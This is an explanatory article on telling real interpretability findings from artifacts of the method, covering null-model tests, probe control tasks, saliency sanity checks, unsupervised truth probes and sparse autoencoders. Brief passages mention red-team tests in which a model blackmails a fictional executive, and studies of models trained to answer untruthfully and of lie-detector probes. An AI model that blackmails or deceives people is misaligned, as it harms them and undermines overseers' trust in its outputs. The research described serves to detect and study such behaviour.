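# How interpretability and red-teaming research tells real findings from artifacts of the method

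## When is a finding about a neural network an artifact?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Red-teaming tries to provoke a network into bad behaviour so that its developers can learn of it before it does harm. Researchers in both fields report findings such as an internal direction that represents honesty, or a tendency to deceive when instructions conflict. Some of these findings are artifacts, meaning that the data, analysis, intervention or test produced them, rather than the network's training. An artifact can arise without any measurement error, and repeating the experiment may give the same numbers every time.

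### A dead salmon and an untrained network

The best-known demonstration comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference between viewing and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a difference at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

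At a threshold of 0.001, about one test in a thousand gives a false positive when there is nothing to find, so 8,064 tests should give about eight. Neighbouring voxels also tend to rise and fall together, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives cluster into something that looks like a brain region. Of the two standard corrections, one limits the chance of even a single false positive across all the tests, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. No voxel survived either correction, even at a lenient threshold of 25%. All the major software packages included these corrections, but in the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant papers in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had used one. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*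 credits it with changing how the field thinks about such corrections.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, repeated the mistake on purpose with BERT, an early language network from Google. They gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. For each sentence, they averaged the network's internal numbers over all the words. At each layer, they then took the principal components of these averages, which are the directions along which the averages vary most, and correlated each component with the label "positive" or "negative". Some pairs of layer and component passed p < 0.05, a threshold that one test in twenty passes by chance. Méloux and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, and they do not expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

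A simple classifier trained on the same random activations also sorted held-out reviews better than chance. This could happen without luck, because a random network still turns different words into different numbers. A review containing "dreadful" therefore produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a classifier can learn the difference. The accuracy may be real, but it doesn't show that the network had learned anything about sentiment. This is why a comparison with an untrained network is more informative than a comparison with guessing.

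### The basic terms, on one sentence

A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They named the task indirect object identification, and it has become a standard test case.

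Suppose the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" a logit of 11.0 (invented numbers), a logit difference of 4.0. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, so "Mary" is *e*⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "John". Subtracting removes the effect of anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that merely makes some name likely. How well GPT-2 small does the task depends on the measure. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other words compete with both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task.

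As it processes an input, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and components called MLPs transform the information at each position. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. It gives a single number, which researchers often hope tracks a concept such as "this name has already occurred twice". A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations.

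A feature is a direction that researchers take to represent one concept. Researchers find many features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They use directions rather than single neurons because neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Papers define "feature" differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature both predict a concept and affect how the model behaves in relation to that concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the word for any subspace of the model's internal representations and leave what it represents to be established by further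 evidence. Until researchers test it further, a direction from an SAE's dictionary meets only the second definition.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components that carries out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. In their account, these heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

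Researchers test such accounts by interfering with the network as it runs:

- Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, to see what the network loses. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar and remove the information about which name repeats.
- Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Take the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so that "John" becomes the right answer and the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is −4.0. If copying one head's activation from that run into the original moves the difference from 4.0 to −2.0, the copy has covered six of the eight points between the two runs.
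- Steering adds or subtracts a direction during the run in order to change behaviour, for example to push the model towards "John" whatever the sentence says.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four failure modes, and they call for different remedies.

Estimation error covers the familiar statistical problems of having too little data, getting results that change with the random seed, or failing to correct for multiple tests. The salmon's voxels and the correlations in the random BERT are both examples. Bennett and colleagues describe a related error that correcting for multiple tests does not fix. If an analyst picks the voxels with the highest correlations and then reports their correlation on the same data, the figure is too high, because the selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to raise the correlation. Someone who ranks 144 attention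 heads by their effect on a set of prompts and then reports the top head's effect on the same prompts runs the same risk. Measuring the selected voxels or heads again on new data avoids the problem.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, a search for the one attention head that performs the Mary-and-John task will always return a head, because some head always scores highest. But if many heads perform the task together, no single head can account for much of it. More data will identify the top-scoring head more reliably, but the single-head explanation will still be wrong. A large remaining error is a warning sign, but readers won't see it if a paper reports only which candidate scored highest.

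Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In a minimal example from Méloux and colleagues, two pathways each carry the answer, and a circuit made of either pathway alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly. They consider non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems because larger samples and better error bars don't resolve it.

In the last kind of artifact, researchers measure one thing and claim another. The probe on the random BERT measures whether a classifier can recover sentiment from the activations, which doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. Similarly, a red-teaming test might measure how often a model blackmails a fictional executive in one scripted story. Researchers need evidence from other situations to claim that the model tends to behave a certain way in them.

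### Readable, used, and used for this alone

Mismatches of this last kind often come from confusing three claims: that a property can be read from the network, that the network uses it, and that the network uses it for only one behaviour.

A probe might well recover from the final activation whether the example sentence is set in a store or a park, yet the choice between "Mary" and "John" does not depend on the setting. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on tasks that did or did not require a linguistic property, such as tense. Their probes recovered the property about equally well either way. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's representations and measured how much the model's word predictions suffered. The size of this effect was uncorrelated with how accurately a probe could read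 the property. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a property, though it remains a reasonable way to choose what to test next.

Joshi and colleagues explain the distinction using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and the counterfactual (for this very input, would B have been different had A been different?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. In a pilot audit of 185 claims from 50 papers, they judged that 53.5% used wording, typically "encodes" or "the circuit", that a reader could take as stronger than the method allowed. Language models did most of the labelling, and the share fell to 47.0% when the researchers did not count phrases that may be convention as overstatements. They warn against reading the figure as evidence that the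 findings are unreliable. It is best taken as a rough measure of how easily a reader could be misled.

Researchers test for necessity and sufficiency to show that a model uses a component. They also test for selectivity, which Barez and colleagues call specificity, to show that the model uses it for only one behaviour. Suppose S is a set of attention heads, and runs on the Mary-and-John task give the following results, again with invented numbers.

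| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| S ablated | 13.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Equally many random heads ablated | 14.7 | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Everything except S ablated | 13.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

**Necessity** is the share of performance lost when S is removed, which here is 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75. Random heads serve as a comparison because almost any damage hurts performance a little. Their score is 1 − 3.5/4.0 = 0.125, and the finding is the difference between the two scores.

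A low necessity score is harder to interpret than a high one. Wang and colleagues found three "Name Mover Heads" that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A low score shows that the network can perform the task without a component, but the component may still contribute when the network is intact. Joshi and colleagues add that an average over many prompts does not establish that a component is necessary for any particular prompt. That is a counterfactual claim, which requires deciding what else to hold fixed.

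**Sufficiency** is the share of performance that S achieves alone, here 3.2/4.0 = 0.8. For circuits, the usual name is faithfulness, and the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues reached 87%. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models make verbs agree with their subjects, uses "sufficient" differently. It calls a component sufficient if changing its activation has roughly the same effect as swapping the subject in the input between singular and plural. This patching test avoids having to define "everything else", which is awkward for a single component. But a head that can flip the answer when its activation is overwritten may not be able to produce the answer without the rest of the network.

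**Selectivity** compares the damage to the target behaviour with the damage to other behaviours. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. In the example, ablating S lowers performance on the Mary-and-John task by 3.0 points. Suppose it also lowers performance on subject–verb agreement by 0.5 points and on completing repeated phrases by 2.5, all on the same scale. Selectivity is then 3.0/(3.0 + 0.5 + 2.5) = 0.5. If the researchers had not tested repeated phrases, they would have reported 3.0/3.5, or about 0.86, for the same heads. A selectivity score therefore means little without the list of controls, and the most important controls are the behaviours most likely to share machinery with the target. Completing repeated phrases may well share machinery with this task, because the circuit of Wang and colleagues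 includes induction heads. Earlier work had described these as heads that continue a repeated sequence, and in this task they help to signal that "John" has occurred before.

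## Would the method report the same thing for an untrained network?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with an untrained network into a statistical test for any method that produces a numerical score.

### The null-model test

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the score. For a probe this could be accuracy on held-out sentences, and for a circuit it could be faithfulness.
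2. Build a null model by keeping the architecture and replacing the trained weights with random ones.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on the null model, including any search for the best layer or circuit. A probe needs fresh training too. The old probe would fail on the new activations simply because they look different.
4. Repeat with B different sets of random weights and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the trained network's score) / (B + 1)

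Each added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. With B = 20, its chance of ranking first would be 1/21, or about 0.048, so a trained network that outscores all 20 null models just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. If a single null model matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant.

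The test is valid for any number of null models, B, but a small B can make significance impossible after correcting for multiple tests. If someone tests all 12 layers of BERT and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, each layer needs a p-value of at most about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 null models.

### Which null?

Random weights are only one possible null. The table lists the main nulls that Méloux and colleagues suggest and the question each one suits. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and a block is one layer's set of components.

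| Null | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | Architecture and inputs | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Embeddings | Is the property already present in the embeddings? |
| One random block | All other weights | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Is the result tied to particular neurons? |
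| Shuffled labels | Network and activations | Would the analysis find a pattern in meaningless labels? |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture and part of the training | Does the result appear only later in training? |

Some null baselines are useless for some methods. For example, a linear probe trained on rotated activations does as well as one trained on the original activations, because training can find the correspondingly rotated direction.

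The choice of null can decide the result. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, used an AI system to test 141 hypotheses about networks trained on gene activity in single cells. About 27 hypotheses held up against their primary null, but fewer than 15 held up against every null. One hypothesis was that the network scGPT arranges genes in loops. In lung tissue, 11 of its 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than activations with shuffled entries. But none of 24 tests was significant against a null that kept each gene's number of neighbours and changed which genes those neighbours were.

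### Saliency maps that survived randomisation

Researchers learned much about the strengths and limits of randomisation tests from saliency maps. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a network's classification of an image. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a class. Guided Backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network.

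In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of an image classifier called Inception v3 block by block, from the output back to the input. At each step they recomputed the saliency maps for the same images. The maps from plain gradients and a method called GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was random. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had never learned what the digit was.

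These maps looked convincing because they mostly showed edges, and people would expect a bird classifier to rely on a bird's edges. A classical edge detector, which involves no training, produced strikingly similar pictures. Another method, Integrated Gradients, multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized. However, the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This change isn't visible in the strength of the highlighting alone.

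In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of images had biased the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only one object, and trained and random networks may both respond to it, so similar maps for the two networks could both be right. They placed pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed this version of the test.

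A method can also pass the test for bad reasons. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score, because the test rewards maps that change. The paper also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, and a correct map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. This objection is weaker once every layer is random. In a separate test, Binder, Weber and colleagues blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided Backpropagation predicted these effects better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

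The part of the original finding that still holds applies to particular maps, not to Guided Backpropagation as a whole. If a map stays the same after every weight has changed, it gives no information about what the network learned from those images. The method may still be informative on other images, and a map that does change may just be noisy. The test is therefore a reasonable way to catch a misleading map, but a poor way to rank methods.

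### Control tasks for probes

Probes add a complication because they are themselves trained and may learn the task on their own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A powerful probe could identify each word from its activation and memorise that word's usual part of speech.

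To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in the real task. The tag stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these tags, and a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, whereas an ablation's selectivity compares the damage to different behaviours. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe could memorise almost any tags, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden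 layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on that network's output, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so judged by accuracy alone, training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. The probe was less able to memorise tags for individual words from ELMo's second layer, and Hewitt and Liang inferred that its accuracy there depended more on what ELMo had learned about parts of speech.

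Two papers question selectivity as a standard for choosing probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that memorisation is part of knowing a language, since speakers have to memorise words, and that a more accurate probe can be preferable even if its selectivity is low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task reflects the probe alone. Its own prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, although other experiments in the paper suggested that this probe was unusually poor at learning tasks by itself. Random tags depend on the word, and an activation carries information about which word it represents, so selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. The ELMo figures support this, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task using ELMo's first layer and about 65% using its second.

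### What is left of a probe's accuracy

Méloux and colleagues applied the null-model test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None did significantly better than probes on random BERTs, though the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common tag.

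The third task repeated an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, in which a probe reads the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised the blocks. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after all the random blocks. It did slightly better with the trained blocks than with the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings. It was still learned, because the embeddings were trained, but the later layers added less to it than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

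These results are easy to over-read in the other direction, because a random network still carries information from its input, and its architecture may make some of that information easier to read. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) measured both effects in REVE, a network trained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, random features of the raw signal scored 0.505 at detecting epileptic seizures, a fully random REVE scored 0.691, and the trained REVE scored 0.793. The random REVE therefore had about two-thirds of the trained network's advantage over guessing. On a task that involved telling dementia and mild cognitive impairment from normal recordings, the random REVE scored higher than the trained one, 0.667 to 0.570.

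If a probe does equally well on trained and untrained networks, it provides no evidence of learning, but the trained network may still contain the information and use it. The trained BERT, for example, may well use words like "dreadful". The same caution applies when researchers train sparse autoencoders on random transformers. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much the trained network adds to the null, and suggest testing a property that can't be read from the words themselves as a useful contrast. Even a clear improvement over the untrained network shows only that training made the property easier to read, not that the network uses it.

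### A truth direction found without labels

A method can also detect something the network did learn, but under the wrong label. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to recover what a model knows even when its output is false and no person can supply the right answer. CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that behaves as truth should, giving a statement and its negation opposite values.

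Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers gave the model the question followed by "Yes", then the question followed by "No", and recorded an activation each time. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each answer is true. Training adjusts it to minimise the average over all questions of

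(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues expected few properties other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

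Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels. The CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seemed to recover correct answers that the model did not give. The researchers noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

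Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two conditions do not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because its two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Replacing both probabilities with one minus their value reverses the probe's answer to a question but does not change a slightly corrected version of the loss. Reversing selected answers can therefore turn a probe for truth into a probe for any other yes-or-no property with the same loss.

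The theorems show that such probes exist, which does not mean that training will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, and a linear probe may be unable to read the number of letters from a model's activations. In practice, the outcome depends on which properties are prominent there. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding competing properties to the prompts, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters:

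- They ended half of a set of film-review prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", at random. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.
- They added a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive, or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and not the sentiment of the review. A model trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt stated the opinion repeatedly and emphatically.
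- They described Alice as someone who always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not give her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies, while CCS did well on other topics. Simpler methods mostly kept to the right answer.

In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, a probe could succeed without representing anyone's beliefs, just by checking whether the prompt used the same word twice, such as "positive" and "positive".

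The consistency conditions also contributed little to the accuracy. Burns and colleagues had tried a method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It scored 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar answers question by question. Most of the accuracy seems to come from pairing the statements, which removes nearly everything except the difference between the two answers.

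The idea that models represent truth separately from what they output has more support than the claim that consistency can identify it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes models that researchers trained to give untruthful answers in certain contexts. Probes on the models' middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalised well from truthful examples to untruthful ones. But in *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS and a probe trained with labels both failed to generalise in basic ways. The disagreement suggests that whether a probe generalises depends heavily on the model and the examples.

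Comparison with an untrained network would not have shown which property CCS had found. Trained models represent sentiment and may also represent Alice's opinion, so a probe for either could do better on a trained network than on an untrained one. Researchers exposed the problem by building data in which truth and a rival property gave different answers. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that adding more consistency rules would not fix it, because representing many people's beliefs helps a model predict human writing, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Labels would help separate the two, but people can label only the questions whose answers they already know.

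## Do sparse autoencoder features belong to the model or to the autoencoder?

CCS looks for one direction, so researchers could build data that separated truth from the other properties that direction was likely to represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds tens of thousands of directions, and researchers usually infer afterwards what each might represent from the texts that activate it. Because the autoencoder is also trained to minimize its own loss, one of its features may reflect what the model learned, the statistics of the text, or a shortcut that lowers that loss.

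### What the autoencoder computes

The case for SAEs rests on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that some feature directions must then overlap, so a reading along one direction also picks up other features active on the same input. A suitable method can still separate the features if only a few are active at a time.

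An SAE takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than x, often 16 to 64 times as long. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z gives the strength of that feature on this input. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

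The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the other term, an L1 penalty, keeps most entries of z at zero. The loss has no term for meaning or for how the model uses x.

The penalty also shrinks the entries of z that it keeps. Suppose an activation contains only one feature, with strength a. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8 and a strength of 0.15 becomes 0. Newer designs limit the number of active features instead. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that an entry must exceed.

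Tens of thousands of features are too many to read through by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability scoring. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A language model then gets the description and some test texts. In detection scoring, it must pick out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the texts are marked, and it must judge whether those tokens activate the feature. A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if it can be described well.

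### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- The trained model.
- A model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the original matrix.
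- The same random model, but with the trained embeddings and output weights left in place.
- The model as it stood before its first training step.
- A noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

In the noise control, "dog" has a different embedding at each occurrence, so no feature can respond to it consistently.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test descriptions. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on most reconstruction measures. The gap between trained and random models was larger at small sizes, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores separated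 trained from random single-layer transformers.

The scores also changed little with the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active features at a time. These SAEs reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their interpretability scores were similar.

The features from random models help to explain the scores. One was active on the word "tasks" and another on "small". Such features are easy to describe, and even a random network distinguishes one word from another. Multiplying by random weights also preserves sparse structure. If an embedding is a sum of a few directions f_j with strengths a_j, then

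W(Σ a_j f_j) = Σ a_j (W f_j)

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. An SAE could correctly recover such structure although the network had only passed it on. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers. The problem is not confined to language. In *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) report that several kinds of readout from biological networks, sparse dictionaries among them, can reflect properties of the data such as how often a gene occurs.

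Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random models. For each feature, they took the texts that activated it most and calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each token t. They then computed the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3, using base-2 logarithms. Entropy increased from early to late layers in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not increase in this way.

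The noise control had consistently high entropy, as features that respond to nothing in particular do, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. A group of features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores distinguished the trained Pythia-6.9B. These features were active on many different tokens, and their descriptions still predicted when they would be active. In the random models, descriptions generally got worse as the range of tokens grew. The average score hid this difference, so the result counts against the average score but not against every feature included in it.

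Trained and random models are easier to tell apart in chess, where Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because rare words often go with rare concepts, so a feature for a single word already looks meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the same way. This suggests that a random baseline is easier to beat when the features of interest are not already visible in individual inputs.

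### Planted features

An untrained model has no learned features to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead tested SAEs on artificial activations for which they knew every feature an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together at random strengths. They also gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

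They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) between each planted direction and the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary.

When all planted features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. These were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design with a hierarchical dictionary. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any entry in the dictionary. TopK, the fourth design, recovered 99.9% of the planted features, so the task was possible.

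In a more realistic version, some features occurred in about 6% of activations and others in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Given the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous behaviour that the model seldom shows.

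The planted features were active independently of one another, whereas real features are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder. The experiment shows that good reconstruction is not evidence of recovery, but it does not measure the recovery rate for a real language model.

### Frozen dictionaries

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues prevented parts of the SAE from learning and measured what it lost. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared full training with three restricted versions:

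- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder can still learn when to activate each one.
- A frozen encoder has random weights that fix what each feature responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder has directions that can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

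In the probing test, the researchers picked the feature whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on it. In the editing test, they transferred selected feature values from one city to another. A successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the city's language. The table gives their results for BatchTopK.

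| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's headline comparisons suggest that random dictionaries do about as well as learned ones, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability. But the probing and editing scores come from different restricted versions of the SAE. The frozen decoder almost matched full training on probing but fell well short on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well on editing but fell short on probing. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the soft-frozen decoder had only about 72% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The frozen decoder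 in the table also contained some information from the model, because the researchers drew its random directions to match the covariance of real activations.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because training can still add a great deal of information to it. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f any direction perpendicular to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. In a stricter and more convincing test, the researchers required a similarity of 0.95 with the starting direction, which leaves at most 0.31 for any perpendicular direction, and the editing score fell only to 0.681. The encoder was still free to learn in these versions, however, and may account for much of their scores.

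Fully trained SAEs also did better more often than the headline result suggests. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, they scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three runs per version, so a non-significant difference does not show that two versions were equally good. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

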